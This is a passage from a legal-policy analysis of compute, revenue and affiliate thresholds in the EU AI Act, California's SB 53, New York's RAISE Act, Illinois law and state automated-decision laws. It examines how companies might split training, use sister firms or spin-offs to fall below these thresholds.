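The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and have no rule for a series. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not settle whether even a single firm's successive changes are counted together, and advises firms to keep a running total. Counting one firm's changes together seems fair, since otherwise it could avoid becoming a provider by stopping and restarting its training. It is harder to justify doing this for unrelated firms. Birch did no more than Alder, may not know how much compute Alder used, and would become a provider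 only because it came later.

A plan to stay just below the line could fail if the three firms could neither learn nor estimate how much compute the first company used, because the line would then drop to 3.3×10^24 and each of them would be a provider. The first company's customers are therefore more likely to owe duties if it does not disclose its compute. However, the 30% margin allowed in estimates helps the firms. A firm that reports 0.9×10^25 may have used 1.17×10^25, which is over the line, and still have made an acceptable estimate.

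The first company remains responsible for the model it released. Orrick infers that it is also implicitly responsible for changes below the threshold, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. Without such a contract, the documentation for Cedar's version might cover little more than half of the model's training.

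The gap is wider for a model that starts just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the first company uses 0.9×10^25 FLOP and Alder adds 0.2×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^25, enough for the model to be presumed to have systemic risk. But Alder has used less than a third of the first company's compute, and the first company did not do the additional training. The model may be over the threshold while neither company clearly has the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could argue that the change was significant despite its size, or use its power to designate the model as having systemic risk. In either case, it would still have to decide which company is the provider.

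Splitting the training evenly between two firms would not avoid the threshold. If each contributes 0.6×10^25 FLOP, the firm that finishes the model doubles the compute used to train it and so becomes a provider. That firm must count the compute used to train the weights it received, which brings its total to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

### Commissioned work, consortia and sister companies

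The one-third test applies only to a modifier that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. As with AI systems, a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name is the provider. When several organizations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. The European Commission decides this case by case.

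In a joint project, the Commission counts all the compute toward one model. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had worked under a contract with the first company, their 2.7×10^25 FLOP would have been part of that company's development, and the company would have had to update its documents and risk assessment at each step. The same training can therefore produce different duties depending on whether there was a common plan. Naming a coordinator doesn't solve everything, since a consortium could choose a member with little money and no access to the training records.

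The original provider can't use the one-third test to avoid its duties. Any further training that it does, or that others do on its behalf, counts as training of the same model, so its duties cover even a small update. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that an earlier working paper would have allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model, but the final text applies the compute test only to downstream actors.

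This gives a corporate group a reason to assign the update to a sister company. If the sister company is a downstream modifier, it can add just under a third of the original compute without becoming a provider, and the original provider can treat the update as another company's work. The exemption no longer applies if the sister company acts on the original provider's behalf.

The guidelines contain no rule for corporate groups. They call for a case-by-case assessment of who modified a model, and suggest that control over the weights may be important. On that basis, a sister company that receives the weights from the provider, trains them according to the group's plan and returns the result is acting on the provider's behalf. A sister company with its own product, staff and budget has a stronger case for being treated as separate from the provider. This is the most sensible reading of the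 guidelines, but they do not bind the Court of Justice, and common ownership alone may not be enough to treat two companies as one.

### What each person used in California

California's law on advanced models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

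A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the same specification. The model's total computing power and the person's own contribution must therefore each meet that specification. The definition does not mention affiliates, although the separate revenue test for large frontier developers does.

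Suppose Alder trains a new model with 6×10^25 operations and hands it to Birch, which adds another 6×10^25. The finished model has used 1.2×10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither firm has used more than 10^26. On the most natural reading, the model is a frontier model, but neither firm is a frontier developer. Nobody then has to publish the transparency report that the law requires at release, or report critical safety incidents. The firms' revenue makes no difference, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer.

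An enforcer could argue that Birch must count Alder's share, because the specification includes "the original training run". This reading fits the definition of the model but is hard to reconcile with the words "the person has used". It would also make anyone who slightly fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer.

In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the draft bill covered a person who had trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, with no separate condition on how much computing that person had used. The September version included such a condition, and the committee then listed narrower definitions among the changes made to answer opponents. The condition was probably meant to spare small firms that build on other companies' models, but it also benefits two firms that share the training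 equally.

The gap requires two legal persons, each of which really does its own share of the training. A company that pays a contractor to run half the training has still, in the ordinary sense, used that computing power, just as it uses chips it rents from a cloud provider. If Alder and Birch set up a joint company to do all the training, that company is one legal person and has used 1.2×10^26 operations.

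Unrelated firms have a strong reason not to do this, because Alder must hand its most valuable asset to another company. Two subsidiaries of one parent can do it more easily, since the parent keeps the model throughout. The statute defines "affiliate" and uses the term to combine companies' revenue, but not their computing power. Courts often infer that a legislature deliberately left out of one provision what it included in the next, so an enforcer would probably have to argue that the parent itself used both subsidiaries' computing power.

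### Who counts as a person

A broad definition of "person" could close the gap, but SB 53 doesn't define the word. The law is part of California's Business and Professions Code. The code's general provisions, as reproduced in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009), have no general definition of "person" either, but they do include a rule that the singular includes the plural. That rule is still in force, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 16*. "A person" who has used 10^26 operations could then mean two persons who have used that many between them. Under SB 53, courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

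That argument is reasonable but not strong. The rule on plurals doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, and its more natural reading is that several persons can each be frontier developers, not that a court may add their compute together. The legislature used the word "collectively" in the revenue test, where it wanted amounts added together.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's compute test almost word for word, but it covers groups more clearly because its definition of a person includes any "group of persons acting in concert". Because Alder and Birch agreed to divide the training, they would count as one person that had used 1.2×10^26 operations. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

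The New York definition covers companies that deliberately split the training of a model, including sister companies that follow a common plan. It does not cover everyone who contributes to a model. If Alder publishes its weights and Birch downloads and extends the model with no contact between them, they have not acted in concert. The definition also leaves open which member of a group must file the reports.

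California could adopt the same wording. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but under the final law only the legislature can change it.

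### Distillation

A company can also build on another's training without obtaining the model's weights, by training a small "student" model on the outputs of the other company's large "teacher" model. This method, called distillation, can give the student much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, the European Commission requires the student's provider to count the compute used to train the student and to generate any private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 5×10^25 FLOP, generating its answers took 10^24, and training the student on them took 2×10^24. The student's total is 3×10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Counting the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.3×10^25, which is above it.

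Which company does the distilling may also matter. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A student made by the teacher's own provider might therefore share the teacher's status, even though the student's own compute is low. A student made by another company would not, so a group could again gain by giving the work to a sister company. In principle, the EU rules would still treat a student as having systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute.

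SB 53 has no alternative test based on capability. A newly trained student model is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, so it is probably outside the definition unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The New York law signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The 2026 amendment replaced that text and left distillation out.

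### Treating partners as one developer

Casper and colleagues propose a stricter method, which is not designed for any particular statute. They would count all the compute a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions and teacher models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They say this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended counting only the training that leads directly to the final model. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of the work into stages that don't count.

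One definition of a developer addresses split training by allowing a single developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership. Under this definition, Alder and Birch are one developer that used 1.2×10^26 operations, which exceeds California's compute threshold. They would still count as one developer if they published a half-trained model for one another to download, as long as they had a contract to do so.

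The proposal exempts open models and data that a developer obtains free from others, partly because the compute used to produce them is often impossible to trace. This is more lenient than the Commission's method, which counts the compute behind any weights a provider reuses. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, the previous six months, so that it can't exempt its own work.

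A test of formal partnership is easier to apply than a test of whether organizations acted in concert, because a regulator can ask for the contract, but it is also easier to avoid. Two subsidiaries that take instructions from the same parent may need no contract with each other, so a statute that adopted the proposal would have to name affiliates as well as partners. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Orrick identifies a firm that has divided a training run to escape a legal duty. DeepSeek's figure shows how much a narrow count can leave out, but the company was reporting a cost rather than trying to stay below a threshold.

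## Revenue thresholds and affiliates in state laws on frontier AI

In California, New York and now Illinois, a compute test determines whether a developer of advanced models is covered, and a revenue test determines the extent of its obligations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because the revenues are combined, a business can't avoid the threshold just by dividing itself into subsidiaries. But the meaning of "affiliate" depends on "control", which all three legislatures left undefined. The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on models before its annual revenue reaches $500 million.

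### Three laws with almost the same tests

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a bill that the law firm Shumaker describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

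The table is based on California's statutory definitions as Counsel Stack reproduces them, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became the amended RAISE Act.

| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute behind a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
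| Revenue of a large developer, with affiliates | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| Meaning of "control" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| "Person" includes a group acting in concert | No definition of "person" | Yes | Yes |
| University exemption | None | For academic research at accredited institutions in the state | None |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
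| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois words its compute test slightly differently from the other two laws. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits their reference to what "the person has used". If two firms each do half of the training, Illinois could argue that the firm that finishes the model has trained a frontier model, even though the other firm did the first half. The firm would answer that "using" refers to its own computing power. If the firms had a common plan, Illinois would have a second argument, because its law defines a person the same way New York's does.

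Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

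Only large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. In Illinois, the framework and the audit both become compulsory in 2028.

The revenue test also decides who can be fined. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, apply only to large frontier developers. California's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue and no affiliates would break the law if it concealed a critical incident, but would face no such penalty. The states might find a remedy in other laws, since the New York and Illinois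 acts leave duties under those laws intact. Otherwise, the lower tier of duties depends largely on developers' willingness to comply.

### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A university that trained a frontier model and sold access to it would lose the exemption for the sales. The exemption for Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that share a state-backed computing centre, is not limited to academic research.

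Illinois has no equivalent. Under Illinois and California law, a private university that trained a frontier model would probably be a *large* frontier developer, because the test counts gross revenue from every source. A big research university can easily take in $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospital fees without selling any AI. Few universities could pay for 10^26 operations today, so the difference between the states matters little for now, but it would matter more if computing became much cheaper.

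### What "affiliate" and "control" mean

All three laws define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory's affiliates therefore include its parent company, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries. In New York and Illinois a "person" can be an individual, so a laboratory and a car manufacturer controlled by the same entrepreneur are affiliates even if neither owns a share in the other.

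The laws do not specify how much power amounts to control. Their definition of an affiliate closely follows a long-standing formula in American securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. California's Corporations Code uses a similar definition for most purposes, but requires more than half of the voting power for some. New York's insurance law also defines control as power over management, and presumes it once somebody holds ten percent of the votes.

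None of these definitions governs the AI laws. A court would probably begin with the securities formula, because the legislatures borrowed the wording that goes with it. Control would then be a question of fact about votes, board seats and contracts, and a company could be found to have control even with a stake below fifty percent.

The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue toward the threshold if the company controls the laboratory, and none of it otherwise. A company with $60 billion in revenue that controls a laboratory adds the full $60 billion, however small its stake.

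The term "gross revenues" is also ambiguous. If a laboratory sells $300 million of services to its parent, which resells them to the public for $400 million, and neither has other income, their separate revenues add up to $700 million, which is over the threshold. Consolidated accounts leave out sales within a group, so they would show $400 million, which is below it. The word "collectively" doesn't settle which figure applies. Similarly, an independent laboratory that sells through a cloud company might record either everything customers pay or only its own share, so two laboratories with equally popular models could fall on different sides of the threshold.

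Affiliates' revenue counts toward a laboratory's total, but the affiliates do not take on its duties. The laboratory must write the framework and pay any penalty, even if its parent holds all the money. If the laboratory hands its finished model to a sister company that sells access to it, the sister company is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. A transparency report is due when a frontier developer makes a model available to a third party. To require one here, the state would have to show that the sister company is a third party or that the laboratory is releasing the model through it. None of the three laws expressly addresses such arrangements, although the vetoed SB 1047 had a clause on corporate structure.

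### Four laboratories

These four invented laboratories have each trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, so all are frontier developers. They differ in ownership and income.

#### A new laboratory with a rich parent

If a supermarket chain with $2 billion in annual revenue set up a wholly owned laboratory, the laboratory would be a large frontier developer even if it had sold nothing. Full ownership is control under any definition, and the chain's revenue counts even though it comes from groceries. In New York, a person becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and the laboratory would have to register before doing any of that work in the state.

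Putting a holding company between the chain and the laboratory would change nothing, because indirect control also counts. The chain would have to give up control of the laboratory. Because it built the laboratory to use its models, it would probably find that harder than writing a safety framework.

#### A well-funded start-up

An independent start-up has raised $3 billion from investors and had $50 million in revenue last year. It is below the $500 million threshold because money that investors pay for shares is not revenue in the ordinary sense. It must produce the short transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit and doesn't have to register.

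A start-up with little revenue of its own could still exceed the threshold because of its investors. If one investment fund controls the start-up, the revenue of the fund and of every other company it controls also counts. If the start-up has many small investors and a founder who holds most of the votes, the investors' revenue doesn't count, though revenue from any other businesses the founder controls does. A founder with no other businesses may therefore keep the start-up in the lower tier for as long as it focuses on research rather than sales, even if its models are as capable as those of the largest companies.

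#### A 49% stake

A technology company with $60 billion in revenue might own 49% of a laboratory that earned $100 million last year. If one founder holds the other 51% of the votes and the technology company has no special rights, the founder has control, so the laboratory is below the threshold. If thousands of small shareholders hold the 51% instead, the technology company can probably win most votes and choose the board, which would make the laboratory large under the securities formula.

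Contracts can have the same effect as votes, for example by giving the technology company the right to appoint most of the laboratory's directors or approve its budget. Being the laboratory's only supplier of computing power would give the company great influence, but not necessarily the power to direct management. A 49% share of the profits may carry no votes.

If New York adopted the presumption in its insurance law, the technology company would have to prove that it did not control the laboratory. Under a majority-of-votes test, a company could hold just under half the votes and keep most of the practical benefits of ownership. The securities formula is harder to avoid than a majority test, but it leaves honest investors less certain whether they count as having control.

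#### A spin-off in its first year

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, a listed company with $2 billion in revenue spins off its AI division and gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders. Nobody controls both companies. The 2027 test uses revenue from 2026, when the new company did not exist.

The definition of an affiliate is in the present tense, so it most naturally covers only current affiliates. On that reading, the former parent's revenue does not count, and the spin-off has no 2026 revenue of its own, so it is not large in 2027. If it then earns $450 million between March and December, its annual rate is $540 million, but the laws have no rule for annualizing revenue from part of a year. Under their plain wording, the spin-off stays in the lower tier for 22 months, through 2028, although it may be running the same models with the same staff as before.

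An enforcer could argue for counting the affiliates a developer had during the year when the revenue was earned, or for treating the division's old sales as the new company's. Either reading would serve the purpose of the laws better, but New York's text makes both harder to defend. Its ownership-disclosure rule mentions a company's "predecessors" but its revenue test does not, which suggests that the legislature deliberately left them out of the test.

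The present-tense reading can also increase a developer's duties. If a large company bought the start-up in the second case midyear, the start-up would immediately become a large frontier developer, because its new parent's revenue for the preceding year would count. A start-up that grew independently from $50 million to $5 billion in revenue in a single year would keep its lighter duties until the following January.

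A spin-off like this would be a drastic way to avoid publishing a framework, and companies usually separate a division for other reasons. Rearranging subsidiaries within the group would not avoid the requirement.

### How the tests were chosen

The first version of New York's RAISE Act used spending to determine which developers it covered. The state's legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. According to a summary on JD Supra, the version passed in June covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as certain cheaper models distilled from them. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training them, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

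Under that test, the well-funded start-up would have been a large developer once its training costs passed $100 million. The spin-off would have found it harder to argue that it was new if it had paid for the training itself. Neither company's revenue, nor when it was earned, would have mattered.

A spending test, however, depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, the same training costs $97 million, and a developer with one such model is no longer covered, even though the model is the same.

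Hochul instead objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment aligned New York with California, which meant replacing the spending test with a revenue test. Illinois then adopted the same definition, so developers have a single definition across the three states, but all three laws share the same gaps.

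Before California enacted SB 53, amendments raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025. Other concessions to opponents included removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A laboratory earning $300 million would have had the full set of duties under the earlier draft but has the lighter set under the enacted law.

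The same amendments replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust coverage with yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology. The department must also consider the definition of a large frontier developer. Its deadline is 1 January 2027, and it is unclear whether it has issued any recommendations yet. Only the legislature can act on them, so this process is a slow way to correct a threshold that companies can cross in a few months.

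### Revenue as a measure of danger

The main objection to the revenue test is that commercial success is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The start-up's model could help someone build a biological weapon as readily as an equally capable model from a company with a hundred times the revenue. The start-up may also have fewer safety staff and more pressure to release quickly. The supermarket's laboratory has the full set of duties because of sales that are unrelated to its model's risk.

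Supporters of the revenue test usually argue that the compute test already selects for dangerous models, and that the revenue test only spares small firms the cost of paperwork and audits. Companies need specialists to write and maintain a safety framework, and this fixed cost is a greater burden for a company with fifty employees than for one with fifty thousand. A rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow might also protect them from competition.

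This reply is weaker than it looks for the companies that now meet the compute test. A firm that has spent well over $100 million to train a model can afford to explain how it manages the risks. The duties are also fairly light by design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. If transparency is the main requirement, it would place little burden on a start-up with $3 billion.

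The trade-offs of a revenue threshold may change as more developers pass the compute threshold. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counts a handful of models above 10^26 operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will presumably come from firms that are small by any measure, and a revenue threshold would then spare small firms, as its defenders intend. It would also leave more models with serious capabilities in a tier without required frameworks or penalties.

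A law could exempt small firms but still cover rich ones if it applied to any developer that exceeded either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. The $1 billion research-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted would cover the start-up if it spent its money within about two years, and New York's original $100 million test would have covered it sooner. If either test were added as an alternative to the existing one, the affiliate rule would still apply to the supermarket's laboratory, and a firm with modest revenue and spending would stay in the lower tier. The law would then need a way to price computing power that a company owns or receives from an investor, which revenue accounts do not provide.

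### Registration and ownership disclosure in New York

New York's amended law also requires large frontier developers to identify themselves and their owners. Section 1428 bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay their share of the cost of administering the law.

The statement must give:

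- the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, and the addresses of its principal office and its New York offices;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers the state's questions about the law.

For a privately held company, the significant owners are everyone with a beneficial interest of at least 5%, meaning they enjoy the benefits of ownership even if the shares are in another name. The company must also list anyone who held such an interest in the preceding five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the company only has to list those who own at least 50% of the developer.

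The two rules overlap when a listed company controls a private laboratory. A listed company with a 49% stake must be named in the statement if the laboratory's private status determines which rule applies, but not if the company's own public status does, because the threshold is then 50%. The text is unclear about which status counts, but the first reading makes more sense because the laboratory's own shares are not publicly traded.

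A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported facts change materially. A missing or false statement can cost the developer $1,000 a day, in addition to unpaid assessments and any other penalties. The office that runs the system must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Illinois copied nearly all of this but requires renewal every year.

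DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Neither the statute nor the state's announcement of the portal named a company the law covers, and the portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

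The ownership lists could help the state determine who controls a laboratory, and the five-year history would reveal a parent that had recently sold its stake. But only large frontier developers have to file. A laboratory that decides its 49% shareholder does not control it will also decide that it is not large, so it will not send the state the information needed to check that decision. If the laboratory is wrong, it has broken the law, but the state has to find out some other way.

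Section 1429 of the New York State Senate text provides a remedy by letting the office adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could define control and require every frontier developer to report its revenue, its main owners, and their voting and contractual rights. This would let the state, rather than the laboratory, decide whether the laboratory is large, and a small laboratory would only have to file a few pages of paperwork.

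## Employers, small firms and human review in state laws on automated decisions

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the few companies that train very large models. Other state laws apply to the many employers, lenders and landlords that use software to help decide whom to hire, lend to or house. Legislatures have had to decide how much the software must contribute to a decision before these laws apply, and whether small businesses must comply. Depending on these choices, an employer may be able to avoid a law by having a person approve what the software recommends, or a large company may be able to avoid it by having a small one run the software.

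### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (SB 205, 2024) regulated AI in "consequential decisions", which were those that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got a job, a loan, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or essential government services. A system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it.

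The act defined a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado that used a high-risk system, and a developer as a person doing business there that developed an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. These roles roughly match the deployer and provider in the EU AI Act. Under the Colorado act, however, a customer that modified a system became its developer only if the change created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination.

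An output was a substantial factor if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome, even if it did not. If a loan officer read a machine-generated credit score and then refused a loan, the score counted even if she would have refused anyway. An employer therefore could not avoid the act just by leaving the final decision to a person.

Deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and publish a summary of the systems they used. They also had to notify the people affected and offer an appeal after an adverse decision. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees could skip the programme, the assessments and the public summary, but only if it did not train the system on its own data and kept to the uses the developer had disclosed.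 Deployers of any size still had to take reasonable care, give notice and offer appeals.

The headcount rule did not mention affiliates, unlike the revenue tests in the frontier laws. A landlord with 300 employees might have qualified by moving its tenant screening to a subsidiary with ten.

### What replaced it

The legislature moved SB 205's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both bills, called the earlier one "pretty aggressive", CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported.

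Colorado's replacement statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The statute's effective-date clause appears to postpone the repeal of SB 205, the 2024 act, until the same day. Read literally, that would leave SB 205's duties in force for six months from 30 June 2026, but Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that SB 205 will never take effect. In practice, no company in Colorado appears to face enforcement under either act in December 2026.

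From January, the new act will cover deployers and developers of technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It has no exemption based on headcount, so a deployer with ten employees has the same duties as a larger one. The burden on small businesses is light, because the legislature also dropped the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments for everyone, as the National Law Review notes. A deployer must still give notice before using the technology and explain the technology's role within thirty days of an adverse outcome. It must then let the person correct wrong data and, as far as commercially reasonable, obtain human review. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the problem.

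An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. In the loan example, the bank could now argue that the score had no effect because the officer would have refused the loan anyway. The state could answer that the act lists scoring as a way of affecting an outcome. The Attorney General may settle such disputes in advance by adopting presumptions and objective indicators.

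The new act excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. To qualify, a vendor might replace a score of 45 out of 100 with a paragraph describing the applicant's experience as thin. A second exclusion, for summaries in consequential decisions, doesn't apply if the system produces an inference that materially influences the outcome. The first exclusion has no such condition, so the vendor would rely on it, and the state would have to argue that a tool that judges applicants is not "solely" summarizing.

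The act excludes a chatbot only if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. The act counts the intention of any "person", which seems to include the employer. A recruiter who deliberately uses a general chatbot to rank applicants would then bring it within the act, even if the vendor's terms forbid it.

### Connecticut and California

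Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in late May 2026. Its employment provisions cover technology whose output is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision (Workforce Bulletin, *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*). They require disclosure but not risk assessments, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

California's rules, issued by the state's privacy agency, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" it, according to SHRM's *What Is ADMT*, but the final version left that out. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without "human involvement". According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, human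 involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

| Point | Colorado's new act | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Employment, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care, public benefits | Employment | "Significant decisions", including employment |
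| Who uses the technology | Anyone doing business in the state | Any employer that puts it into use | Businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data |
| Required role of the software | Materially influences the decision | Substantial factor in making or influencing it | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Effect of adding a competent reviewer | Still covered if the output affects the outcome | Probably still covered if the output remains a substantial factor | Outside the rules |
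| Duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The law firm Littler notes that California's privacy rules do not cover small employers and non-profit organizations. These exclusions come from the state's general privacy law, which was not designed around the risks of automated hiring.

Connecticut's start date may give employers a reason to install software early. According to Ogletree Deakins, a deployer there is an employer that "puts into use" the technology on or after 1 October 2027. An employer that installed its software in September could argue that it had already put it into use. The state could reply that the employer puts it into use again with each new vacancy. An employer covered from October would also have no guaranteed chance to correct violations, because that guarantee ends on 30 September 2027 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). After that, the state can choose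 whether to offer one.

Coverage can also depend on whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Colorado's new act covers work that creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", so it probably doesn't cover a delivery company that uses software to select independent contractors. California's rules expressly include independent contracting.

### A small firm in the middle

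Suppose a hotel chain with 5,000 employees recruits through Pike, a fictional agency with twelve. Pike uses a large vendor's software to rank applicants and sends the chain the top ten.

Under SB 205, Pike would have been a deployer, but it could have skipped the impact assessment because of its size. The chain could have argued that it was using Pike's advice and not an AI system. An enforcer could have answered that the term "substantial factor" included any AI recommendation used as a basis for the decision, no matter who ran the software. The vendor would still have had a developer's duties, but it would only have had to supply the information needed for an assessment. Pike would have had to publish any suitable assessment that the vendor had completed and given it, but arguably had no such duty if the vendor had not done one. So possibly nobody would have assessed the software's effect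 on applicants. Because the act never operated, there is no record of anyone avoiding an assessment this way.

Pike has all the deployer duties under Colorado's new act. The chain's position is less clear, because SB 205 defined "deploy" as "use" and the new act leaves the word undefined. If Pike is the only deployer, a rejected applicant can ask it to reconsider the ranking, but Pike cannot reverse the chain's decision. California's privacy rules would cover Pike only if its revenue or the volume of personal data it handles is large enough, and a busy recruitment agency might well handle that much.

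A similar gap can arise between software companies. Under Colorado's new act, the original developer of a system stops being its developer when an "unaffiliated" company changes the system's intended use. A small software firm that turns a general tool into a hiring tool would take over the developer's duties. A corporate group cannot shift those duties to a sister company in this way, because the two companies are affiliated.

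Large companies can still use an intermediary to avoid giving notices and explanations, but discrimination law makes it much harder to use one to avoid liability for a discriminatory result. California's employment regulations of October 2025 recognize that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, as Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025) explains. In Colorado, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers when AI contributes to unlawful discrimination, and the new act generally voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own violations.

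### Workday and the "controlling factor"

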